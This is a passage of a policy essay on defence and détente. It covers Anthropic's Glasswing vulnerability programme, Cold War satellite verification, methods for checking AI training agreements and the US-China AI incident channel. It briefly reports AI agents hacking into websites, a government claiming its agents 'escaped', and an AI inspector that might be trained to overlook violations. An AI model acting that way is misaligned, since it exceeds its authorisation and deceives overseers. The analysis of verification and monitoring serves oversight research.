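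Early access also favours organisations that already have strong security teams. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, a small hospital benefits only after it installs the update. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost, distribution and a lack of staff can delay the use of existing repairs.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In the first month of Glasswing, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic said in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities by July. This figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws whether or not they had been fixed.

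More detail is available on open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. It reports flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The table combines May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) with November figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
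|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled over these months, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers made about 100 known repairs a month. At that rate, the November backlog would take almost four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Some of these flaws are minor. The true number of repairs is also probably higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Still, the pace is slow compared with a head start of four to seven months.

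The security company VulnCheck is more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The ledger and the dashboard clearly count fixes differently, and Anthropic should explain why. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier about a lack of detail. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found something "fishy" in the data and disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

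Many of the findings are also unverified. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them. About 91% of those were real. Help Net Security warns that this was probably not a random sample, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

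The model also tends to rate flaws as more serious than they are. In a group of 27 published flaws, it rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent reviewers assessed them. To exploit one of the flaws, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password. The code alone does not show how people set up and protect a system, so someone who knows the system has to judge the danger. Maintainers therefore cannot rely on the model's ratings alone to decide which flaws to fix first.

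Repair is much faster when an organisation fixes its own code. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company can tell its engineers to fix a flaw today, whereas a volunteer maintainer has to find time to check the report and write a repair that does not break anything. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Help Net Security also cites a survey of more than 80 American security leaders, in which 37% said their biggest obstacle was finding more flaws than they could fix, and only 11% planned to put their next investment into more detection. Money for maintainers, and AI that writes and tests repairs, would probably help defence more now than another scanner.

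Even releasing a repair creates danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. AI shortens the time they need. In an Anthropic test, Mythos Preview started from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other protections, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox. But the company also turned a known flaw in the Linux operating system into full control of a machine in less than a day, for under $2,000. A hospital that takes a month to install updates used to be at risk mainly from skilled attackers, but models like this could enable many others to attack it.

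### Biological defence

Defence against a biological attack has similar stages. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Hospitals can test patients and cities can test sewage to detect an outbreak early. Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment then limit the damage.

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, an alarm that comes 20 days sooner lets the response begin when the outbreak is one-sixteenth the size. AI might help by spotting unusual patterns in test results, and it might speed up the design of drugs and vaccines.

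Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration against biological weapons, because these appear much easier to make than to defend against. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person, and better AI removes only some of these delays. Generous and colleagues, who propose rapid countermeasures, note that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

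Defences that work without identifying the pathogen avoid part of this problem. Good masks and ventilation reduce the spread of any airborne disease, much as closing off unused code protects against flaws nobody has found.

AI developers can also try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of their models. In October 2026, AISI reported on filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which predict or design proteins. Filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not last if someone fine-tunes the released model on their own data. Restricting access to a biological tool has a similar weakness if a coding agent can rebuild the tool from the published paper, a possibility AISI has also tested. These measures may slow an attacker, but a government should not rely on them in place of vaccines and early warning.

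### When defence also deters

A better defence deters an attacker if it makes an attempt look like a waste of money. Suppose a successful breach is worth 100 to an attacker and each attempt costs 30. The attacker will try to break into a network if attempts succeed 87% of the time, but not if they succeed 18% of the time, since it would then spend 30 to gain 18 on average. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to 5, attacking is worthwhile even at the 18% success rate. The network's defences still stop 82% of attempts, but they no longer deter the attacker.

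When attacks take few resources to launch, defences therefore tend to stop deterring them and only limit the damage. This is especially true of criminals who scan the whole internet for weak systems, because they never decide whether to attack a particular network. An attacker who does choose targets may be deterred from one network but move on to another.

Most software repairs also do little to deter attackers because, as Libicki argued, attackers cannot judge a network's defences without trying to break in. Glasswing is unusually public, which could persuade some attackers that the largest companies have become harder targets. But Anthropic publishes the number of reported flaws that have not yet been repaired, which might encourage attackers.

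VulnCheck could attribute 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knew of attacks that exploited only two of them. The small number of exploited flaws is weak evidence of deterrence, since attackers may not have known about the other flaws or may have had easier ways in.

Detection may be better at deterring patient, well-equipped attackers. An intelligence agency that gets caught can lose both its access and the secret flaw it used, because the victim can study the attack and warn others. An agency with few such flaws will hesitate to use one on a closely watched network, though less so if AI can quickly find it another.

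The ability to recover from an attack deters some attackers but not others. Criminals who lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom have less to gain if they know the hospital has good backups. The same backups would not discourage a spy who only wants to copy the records.

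## Supporting détente and agreements

Good backups may discourage a criminal, but they don't help settle disputes between governments. To settle a dispute, a state has to negotiate with its rival as well as defend against it. In the 1960s, NATO had to decide whether one alliance could do both.

NATO answered in December 1967 with the Harmel Report, named after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed it. The report set the alliance two main tasks. The first was to keep enough military strength to deter aggression, and to defend members' territory if deterrence failed. The second was to work towards a more stable relationship with the East, in which governments could resolve the political disputes behind the Cold War. According to NATO's *Harmel Report* (2022), a history on the alliance's website, the 1967 report called collective defence "the necessary condition" for effective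 policies of détente.

Détente would fail without defence, but defence alone would not bring it about. The likely reasoning is that a government with secure borders can make concessions more safely, and an opponent that cannot win by force has more to gain from talks.

The report also had to keep the alliance together. France had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966, and from 1969 any member could withdraw at a year's notice. The fifteen governments that had to agree on the text differed over détente, with Britain fairly optimistic and West Germany sceptical. Giving the alliance two tasks let both camps sign. The report is therefore better evidence of what the allies could accept than of whether defence makes détente possible.

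### Whether strength and détente undermine each other

Some critics thought détente would weaken defence. General Creighton Abrams, the US Army's chief of staff, complained in 1973 that the word gave people who wanted smaller forces an argument for cuts. A group of American scholars suspected Moscow was using détente to lull the United States while the Soviet Union overtook it militarily. Others thought armed strength would ruin détente, since forces one side considers defensive can frighten the other into building more.

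In *Detente and Deterrence*, written for the US Army War College, Dunn (1977) disagreed with both. He accepted that the superpowers faced a dilemma, because both needed to avoid nuclear war but each felt it had to counter every advantage the other gained. He concluded that they would have to pursue détente and deterrence together, and that military power was necessary for détente.

His evidence is mostly that leaders on the two sides said very similar things. President Nixon claimed in 1974 that the progress towards peace would have been impossible without American military strength. The Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, credited his country's first successes in peaceful coexistence to its ability to deter the West. Admiral Gorshkov, who led the Soviet navy, said much the same about his ships. But Soviet officials disagreed about détente. Some saw it as a tactic in an inevitable struggle,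 while others, such as the America specialist Georgi Arbatov, wanted to slow the arms race and spend the money at home.

Dunn warns that public statements can reflect an interest group's views. This applies to several of his own examples, because generals and admirals have a reason to say that peace depends on funding their forces. The statements still show that powerful people in both countries held Harmel's view, so neither government was likely to give up its forces to improve relations.

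The United States and the Soviet Union could both have what they wanted only if they accepted rough equality. President Ford promised in 1975 to keep American forces "second to none", a standard two countries can both meet if their forces are equal. But they also have to agree on how to measure strength. Dunn describes Americans who compared throw weight, the payload that missiles can carry, and found the Soviet Union ahead. Others counted warheads and found the United States ahead. If each government used the measure on which it trailed, both would build more weapons and believe they were only catching up.

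### A purpose or a restraint?

An arms agreement can choose something to measure, such as the number of missile launchers, and limit it. The limit restrains capabilities that governments hold for other purposes, and the launchers a treaty allows still serve those purposes. But someone has to count the launchers, and the satellites that do this can have cooperation as a purpose because they help the agreement last.

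Capabilities can support cooperation by letting one government explain what is happening in a crisis before the other has to guess. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Capabilities can also let each party to an agreement check whether the other is complying. These checks deter violations too, since a party that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

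It is harder for a state to use its own equipment to reassure a rival, that is, to give the rival grounds to believe it is not about to be attacked or cheated. A government is more likely to trust what its own satellites show than what its rival tells it. To reassure a rival, a state often has to leave something visible, let inspectors in, or give up a weapon. Much of the reassurance comes from this restraint, which the rival checks with its own capabilities.

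### Satellites for targeting, warning and verification

Reconnaissance satellites show that these purposes can overlap. In August 1960, an American aircraft caught a capsule of film that a Corona satellite had dropped over the Pacific. Within about a year, Corona photographs had helped American intelligence reduce its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. This was reassuring, because many Americans had feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But such photographs also reveal the launchers' locations, which an attacker could use to target them.

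Satellites also gave warning. Regular photographs could show a military build-up over weeks, and from the 1970s American infrared satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes.

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both agreements relied on "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without mentioning them. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification or impede them by deliberately hiding things.

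These promises applied only to verification that respected international law, but they did not require anyone to stop using satellites for targeting. No one could have enforced such a rule, because the same photograph could go to both a treaty analyst and a war planner. Each government accepted that the other would look at its missile bases because it wanted to look at the other's.

The limits of satellite surveillance also shaped the terms of the agreements. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the 1972 agreement limited launchers. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited missiles with multiple warheads by counting every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them.

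Verification also did not determine what would happen after a violation. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989.

### Checking an AI agreement

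In the opening example, two rivals agree to limit what they run in their data centres. AI can already help with the first step, sorting through monitoring data. The organisation preparing to enforce the treaty against nuclear tests uses a program called NET-VISA to work out which set of earthquakes and explosions would best explain the combined readings from its seismic stations around the world. In its developers' tests, NET-VISA missed fewer real events than the older software. Human analysts still review the results.

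Similar methods could search satellite images for new data centres. The research organisation Epoch AI already uses such images, along with building permits, to estimate how much power large data centres have. But a photograph of a cooling system cannot show whether the computers inside the building are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with agreements on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would test whether snapshots from a sample of chips matched a declared run. They would also trace chips from the factory, so that nobody could train a model on chips unknown to them.

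Inspectors could check the record of a training run by re-running a random sample of its segments instead of repeating the whole run. Suppose the record has 100,000 segments and the developer has falsified a share f of them. If inspectors re-run k random segments and can always recognise a false one, they catch the developer with probability of about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share falsified | Chance of detection, 60 segments re-run | Chance of detection, 600 segments re-run |
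|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.05% | 3% | 26% |

Re-running 600 segments would take only 0.6% of the original computation. That is enough to catch a developer who has hidden a large part of the training, but it could easily miss a small dishonest change. Spot checks also cannot detect a training run that the developer has left out of the records, so the proposal needs an inventory of chips.

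Shavit later worked with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud on methods for verifying which data a developer had used to train a model. In laboratory experiments on small language models, their methods detected a wide range of attempts to fake the records, which demonstrates part of the idea. But the largest training runs use many thousands of chips, whose calculations do not always give exactly the same results when repeated, and a government trying to cheat would have far more resources than the researchers did.

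### Revealing only what an agreement requires

A developer will not want to show a foreign inspector its model weights or training data. Structured transparency is a set of methods for answering an agreed question without revealing anything else. For the data-centre agreement, the question might be whether a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation.

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that is supposed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. The two governments would agree on a checking program and inspect its code. The developer would load the program and its training records into the enclave, which would run the check and release a signed "yes" or "no". The agreement would also have to limit the number of questions, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million.

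Companies already sell processors with secure enclaves, but an arms agreement would be an unusually hard test of their security, because a government under inspection would have the machines in its own data centres. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using physical access to the machine and equipment that costs less than $1,000. Both parties would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, which would be difficult for China if the chip was American.

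Physicists have demonstrated structured transparency in another field, the inspection of nuclear warheads. An inspector can confirm that a warhead is genuine by sending neutrons through it and counting them on the far side, but the counts would reveal its design. A team led from Princeton found a way to hide them. Suppose a genuine warhead should add 400 counts to a particular detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 600, so that a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000, and preloads the other detectors so that they should reach 1,000 too. If they all do, the inspector learns that the object matches a trusted example and almost nothing more. The inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on the example and which on the object, so the owner cannot rig them. In 2016, the team successfully tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes instead of real warheads.

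Researchers have also proposed using an AI model as the inspector. The model would read the developer's secrets, report whether the developer had complied, and then be deleted. No rival governments have publicly tried this. Each would need to know that the other had not trained the model to overlook violations or leak secrets, and there is not yet a reliable way to check.

If these methods worked, a signed "yes" from an enclave would be useful for verification but reveal very little to a saboteur. A satellite photograph of a missile base, by contrast, is equally useful for verification and targeting. Satellite images of data centres would still have both uses, including for a government considering the kind of sabotage described under MAIM.

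### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have so far worked mainly on communication. In May 2026 they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials soon justified the talks by saying they expected Washington to gain insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Talks meant to reduce danger can also supply intelligence, as satellites did.

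Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in the United States in September. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations. At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

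*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of this, which are worded almost identically. The main difference is that the American text uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would alert each other directly to serious incidents, partly to prevent misunderstandings. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

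The need for such a channel is clear enough. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

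The other government might not believe a message sent over a hotline, because a government that had ordered an attack could also claim that its agents had escaped. A government telling the truth would need evidence, such as logs showing what the agents had been told to do and when the company tried to stop them. Structured transparency might help by letting the other side check the logs without seeing the rest of the company's systems. Neither government has announced anything that provides for this.

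Several more basic matters also remain undefined:

- **What counts as an incident.** The investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If the threshold is too low, routine reports could bury an important one. If it is too high, the first alert might arrive after the damage.
- **Who answers.** In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel. Trade officials can negotiate its terms, but they would probably not be the right people to explain an intrusion into a power grid at three in the morning.
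- **What follows an alert.** The governments have not said whether the recipient must reply, share technical evidence or delay retaliation.

### The Shenzhen meeting and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

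The most specific result came from an interview the next day, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese version was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

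In November 2024, Xi and President Biden set a narrower precedent by agreeing that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the Shenzhen talks, asks what human involvement would mean for the wider range of operations that Bessent described. A commander might approve a whole operation or have to confirm each strike.

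Either rule would be much harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers. A satellite can count silos but cannot show whether an officer studied the evidence before approving a target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The understanding may still influence how each army writes its rules, but it gives each side little reassurance about the other.

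On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Meanwhile, Washington was tightening its technology controls. Around the time of the summit, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese organisations from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in a Hong Kong newspaper, still compares the summit with Cold War détente, because the summit gave the rivals a channel for managing shared dangers. The comparison is partly fair, since the superpowers also kept competing during the détente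 of the 1970s. But the 1972 agreements contained numbers that each side could check, and the Shenzhen talks produced none.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, makes an argument similar to Harmel's. He thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead in AI gives him more freedom to approve talks. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he is right about both, a sense of strength can make it easier to start talks without making a verifiable agreement more likely.

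The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report. There appears to be no public account of it taking place.

Military contacts are easier to trace. Defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a separate group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters between their forces. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, though disagreements within the American administration had slowed it. These talks might supply some of what the AI channel lacks, such as experienced staff and agreed procedures, but neither government has announced a link between the talks and the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet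 again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

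## What it means to convert a capability to another purpose

People use the word "conversion" for several kinds of change, including giving staff new duties and refitting equipment for a new use. If the officers who already discuss military accidents also staffed the new AI channel, they would be serving a purpose they weren't hired for. They would need some training, but the change might take only weeks. Converting a nuclear submarine to a use other than deterrence takes years in a dockyard.

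### Four things called conversion

In the simplest case, the owner keeps the capability as it is and gives it a new aim. After the 1972 arms agreements, the United States could use the same satellite photographs both to target Soviet launchers and to count them for the treaty. Such a change can happen overnight, and the old aim can continue alongside the new one.

Other conversions change the capability itself. Between 2002 and 2008, the US Navy rebuilt four Ohio-class submarines, each of which had 24 tubes for nuclear ballistic missiles. It refitted 22 tubes on each submarine to hold seven conventional cruise missiles apiece, for a total of up to 154. The submarines had served almost purely as a deterrent, and the new missiles let them attack targets on land without using nuclear weapons.

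A government can also give up a capability and use its resources for something else. Under an agreement signed in 1993, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. Only the uranium was put to a peaceful use, since the warheads themselves no longer existed.

Finally, people sometimes say "conversion" when a capability has a second effect as a by-product. In *Power and International Relations*, the political scientist David Baldwin points out that American efforts to deter a Soviet nuclear attack on North America also protected Canada. This was not conversion, because the deterrent protected Canada from the start. Baldwin also gives an example of a harmful by-product, in which a stockpile of arms deters one country but starts an arms race with another.

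A by-product can become a purpose if the owner begins to rely on it. Suppose the United States had kept some missiles only because they protected Canada. Protecting Canada would then have been their purpose, even if the missiles had not changed. This change of purpose would not show that the missiles could do anything new.

### Five tests

Five questions help to judge whether a conversion is real and what it is worth:

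1. Does the capability produce the new effect?
2. How long does the change take?
3. Can the owner reverse it?
4. Does the old purpose survive?
5. Does the opponent notice the change and believe it?

The first question can be answered only for a specific effect and target. Baldwin compares a state's resources to a hand of cards, which nobody can call good without knowing whether the game is poker or bridge. A claim that an army "can also keep the peace" is hard to check until someone says where, and between whom. Baldwin uses the term "paradox of unrealised power" for assuming that a capability must work in its new role and blaming every failure on the people using it. No result could count against a claim defended in this way.

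A conversion that finishes too late is useless. Baldwin imagines planes loaded with nuclear bombs in a crisis that calls for conventional ones. The planes can carry either, but if there is no time to reload them, they may be worse than useless. The owner therefore has to compare the time a conversion takes with how much warning they expect.

A conversion that is easy to undo is better for an owner who may need the old capability again, but it is less convincing to a rival. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is peaceful, and that a peaceful state would convert its offensive forces 80% of the time. If the conversion is easy to undo, an aggressive state might also convert its forces 60% of the time as a trick. Seeing the conversion would then raise the rival's estimate that the state is peaceful to only 57%. If the conversion is so hard to undo that an aggressive state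 would do it only 10% of the time, the estimate would rise to 89%.

Whether the old purpose should survive depends on why the owner is converting the capability. A government hopes to keep the old purpose if it wants more uses from the same army, but if it wants to reassure a neighbour, it has to give up whatever frightened that neighbour.

The opponent's belief is essential for deterrence and reassurance but not for defence, since a secret defence still reduces the damage from an attack.

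The Ohio submarines do well on most of these tests. They can launch conventional missiles, and one fired dozens at Libya in 2011. The conversions took a few years each, and undoing them would be expensive. The four submarines lost their old purpose, but the United States kept its deterrent because the Navy had fourteen others with ballistic missiles. Russia also had reason to believe the conversions were real, because the New START treaty of 2010 let its inspectors check that the converted submarines could no longer launch ballistic missiles.

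### Why a capability built for one purpose may be bad at another

The argument against conversion is that deterrence, defence and cooperation aim at different effects, which require different properties, so a capability built for one purpose will usually lack the properties that another needs.

A secret defence, such as a hidden minefield, can do damage without deterring anyone. The navy that laid the mines can quickly announce them if it decides to deter ships instead, but it cannot make them secret again.

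Deterrence by punishment requires weapons that can reach the attacker's territory, while defence requires protection along every route an attacker might take. Brodie's argument about air defence implies that a few nuclear bombers getting through is enough for retaliation, and also enough for a defence to have failed. A government that wanted to turn its bombers into a defence would need fighters and radar on all of those routes, and the bombers would contribute very little to that.

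Survivability and readiness can also conflict. A missile submarine can hide in deep water, where messages reach it slowly, because retaliation can wait for hours. A weapon meant to shoot down an incoming missile must fire within minutes, so its owner has to keep it ready and connected to its sensors, which can make it easier to find and attack.

This argument works well against giving a specialised capability a new aim and changing nothing else, but less well against reconfiguring it, because many of the parts may still be useful. The Ohio submarines' hulls, reactors, crews and quiet propellers suited the new job, so the Navy mainly had to replace what was in the missile tubes. Much less of a bomber would be useful for air defence. A conversion's cost depends on how much of the new capability the owner already has, and even quite different purposes can require mostly the same equipment.

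### Forces built for many purposes

Some forces are not specialised. An infantry battalion can defend a bridge, stand on a border as a tripwire or patrol a ceasefire line. A government that buys forces like this will have little to convert later.

In *The Future Roles of U.S. Military Power and Their Implications*, Johnsen (1997) advised the US Army to have units that could move between roles quickly with little retraining, because the Cold War had ended and nobody knew what the Army would have to do next. He opposed optimising it either for fighting wars or for preventing them. He expected the Army to deter enemies, compel them, reassure allies and support civilian authorities. He also expected more "preventive defense", which meant using military contacts and peace operations to stop threats from emerging.

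Critics objected that the extra roles would erode the Army's fighting skills and readiness. A battalion that spends six months at checkpoints does not practise with artillery during that time. Johnsen thought this criticism had some merit, but that preventing a war would save enough to justify the extra roles.

His recommendations also show that flexibility has limits, because the Army could not send the same soldiers to do everything. He warned that it had too few engineers, military police and civil affairs specialists (who work with local civilians), and he thought it might need more ground troops overall. One of his options gave the reserves the main responsibility for preventive defence and left the active Army to concentrate on deterrence and war.

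A flexible force also cannot be in two places at once. The Offense-Defense Working Group's *The Future of Containment* (1988), written for an American commission on long-term strategy, describes the US naval and air forces in the Pacific as flexible. It warns that some of them would probably leave in a crisis elsewhere, and that countries in the region would have to mobilise their own forces to fill the gap. The ships could serve either purpose, but they would do less to protect Japan while they were in the Persian Gulf.

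General-purpose forces are therefore good evidence against the claim that one capability cannot serve several purposes, but much weaker evidence that a specialised capability can change purpose after it has been built. An infantry battalion moves easily between roles because its owner prepared it for that in advance, by training it broadly and accepting that it would be less good at any one job.

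### Whether force is fungible

Political scientists argued about a broader version of this question in the 1990s. A resource is fungible if its owner can easily use it for many purposes. Money is the standard example, because the same banknote can buy a meal or a haircut. If military force were as fungible as money, a government could worry less about which kind to buy.

In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, Art (1996) argued that force is fairly fungible, though less so than wealth, and described two ways in which it affects non-military matters. One is spillover. For instance, American protection made Western European governments less afraid of each other, which made it easier for them to open their economies. The other is linkage, in which a government trades military help for something else. In 1967, for example, while Washington was considering withdrawing troops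 from West Germany, the West German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold.

Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered him in the same issue of *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). Baldwin accepts that some resources are more fungible than others, with money, time and information near the top. But he thinks scholars have exaggerated what military force can do and neglected the alternatives. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack but be almost irrelevant to fighting guerrillas. The United States had enormous military resources in Vietnam, but a list of them would have been a misleading guide to who would win.

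They also disagreed about whether force becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. In Baldwin's account, Art and the theorist Kenneth Waltz suggested that it does. Baldwin thinks this is a confusion, because fungibility concerns what someone can do with a given amount of a resource. Rich people can buy more things than poor people, but each of their dollars buys the same things as anyone else's. Similarly, a state with ten aircraft carriers can do more than a state with one, but this does not make any one carrier more versatile.

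Baldwin is right about this, but Art's claim is still useful to a large power. A state with many different forces is more likely to have one that suits a new problem, so it may not need to convert anything. A small state with a single specialised force does not have that option.

Art's two mechanisms, spillover and linkage, also differ from conversion, because both can occur with a force that its owner could never reconfigure. Spillover is a by-product. In linkage, the troops in West Germany kept doing their original job, which was valuable enough to trade for financial help. Baldwin's insistence on a specific target and effect is therefore more useful for judging conversions. Colin Gray similarly argues in the Strategic Studies Institute's *Hard Power and Soft Power* (2011) that the usefulness of force varies with culture and circumstance.

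### Armies that could defend but not invade

In the 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, each said that their armies were for defence, but each had tanks and aircraft that the other could imagine being used in an invasion. Some European researchers proposed rebuilding both sides' armies so that they could stop an invasion but not launch one. Supporters called this non-offensive defence, and German writers spoke of a "structural inability to attack".

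In a 1984 article, Johan Galtung, a Norwegian founder of peace research, described "transarmament", in which a state exchanges offensive weapons for defensive ones instead of giving up weapons, as it would in disarmament. He classified weapons by their range and the size of the area they destroy. A long-range bomber is offensive because it can devastate another country, whereas a short-range anti-tank missile is useful mainly against forces that have already invaded. Galtung wanted to combine defensive weapons with guerrilla units and with civilian resistance, such as strikes and refusal to work for an occupier.

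The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed covering the country with small units armed with anti-tank missiles. Each would defend a few square kilometres that it knew well, and none would be a target worth a nuclear weapon. Lutz Unterseher and his colleagues added mobile armoured forces, which they compared to spiders in a web of local troops. The armoured forces would depend on the local troops for supplies and information, so they could counterattack inside their own country but would struggle to advance far beyond it.

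Military critics' first objection to this was that an attacker can concentrate its forces while the defenders are spread out. Suppose 10,000 missile teams each cover 10 square kilometres, and an attacker sends 1,500 armoured vehicles down a corridor 20 kilometres wide. By the time it has advanced 100 kilometres, it has met the 200 teams in the corridor. If each team destroys three vehicles, the attacker loses 600 and still has 900, while the other 9,800 teams have not fought.

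Longer-range missiles would strengthen the defence. With a range of 20 kilometres, teams on either side of the corridor could join in, and about 600 teams could destroy up to 1,800 vehicles, more than the attacker has. But teams near the border could then also hit targets 20 kilometres inside the neighbouring country, which would make the defence more offensive by Galtung's measure.

A second objection was that a purely defensive army cannot take back what it loses. West Germany was narrow, and about 30% of its people lived within 100 kilometres of its eastern border. A defence that wore the invader down over that distance might succeed militarily and still leave millions of people on a battlefield or under occupation. NATO wanted to stop an attack near the border and to counterattack if that failed, which required tanks. The spiders were meant to answer this objection, but the stronger they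 became, the more they looked like an ordinary armoured force.

Critics also argued that an attacker whose invasion failed would lose the troops it had sent, but its own territory would be safe. Non-offensive defence offers deterrence by denial but gives up most deterrence by punishment, unless the defender or an ally keeps nuclear weapons or bombers for that purpose, which would still threaten the opponent.

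Finally, it is hard to say which weapons are defensive. In October 1973, Egyptian troops attacked across the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and their infantry used anti-tank missiles to beat back Israeli tanks. Advocates of non-offensive defence recommended these kinds of weapons. The war also gives the advocates some support, because the short-range weapons made only a shallow invasion possible. When Egyptian tanks moved beyond the cover of the anti-aircraft missiles a week later, they lost heavily.

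Judged by the five tests, the main strength of non-offensive defence is that it is slow to reverse. An army that had dissolved its armoured divisions would need years to rebuild them, and its neighbours would probably see it doing so. But the original change would also take years, and in that time the army might be good at neither way of fighting. Critics and supporters disagreed most about whether its ability to defend would survive the change, and no large European army ever tried the full design.

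NATO was moving in nearly the opposite direction. The Offense-Defense Working Group recommended accurate, long-range conventional missiles that could strike an invading army, but acknowledged that such weapons raise "the possibility of decisive strikes at the outset of non-nuclear combat". Although NATO wanted the missiles for defence, Soviet planners would have had to consider that Soviet airfields and command posts could be targets.

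### Gorbachev's reductions of December 1988

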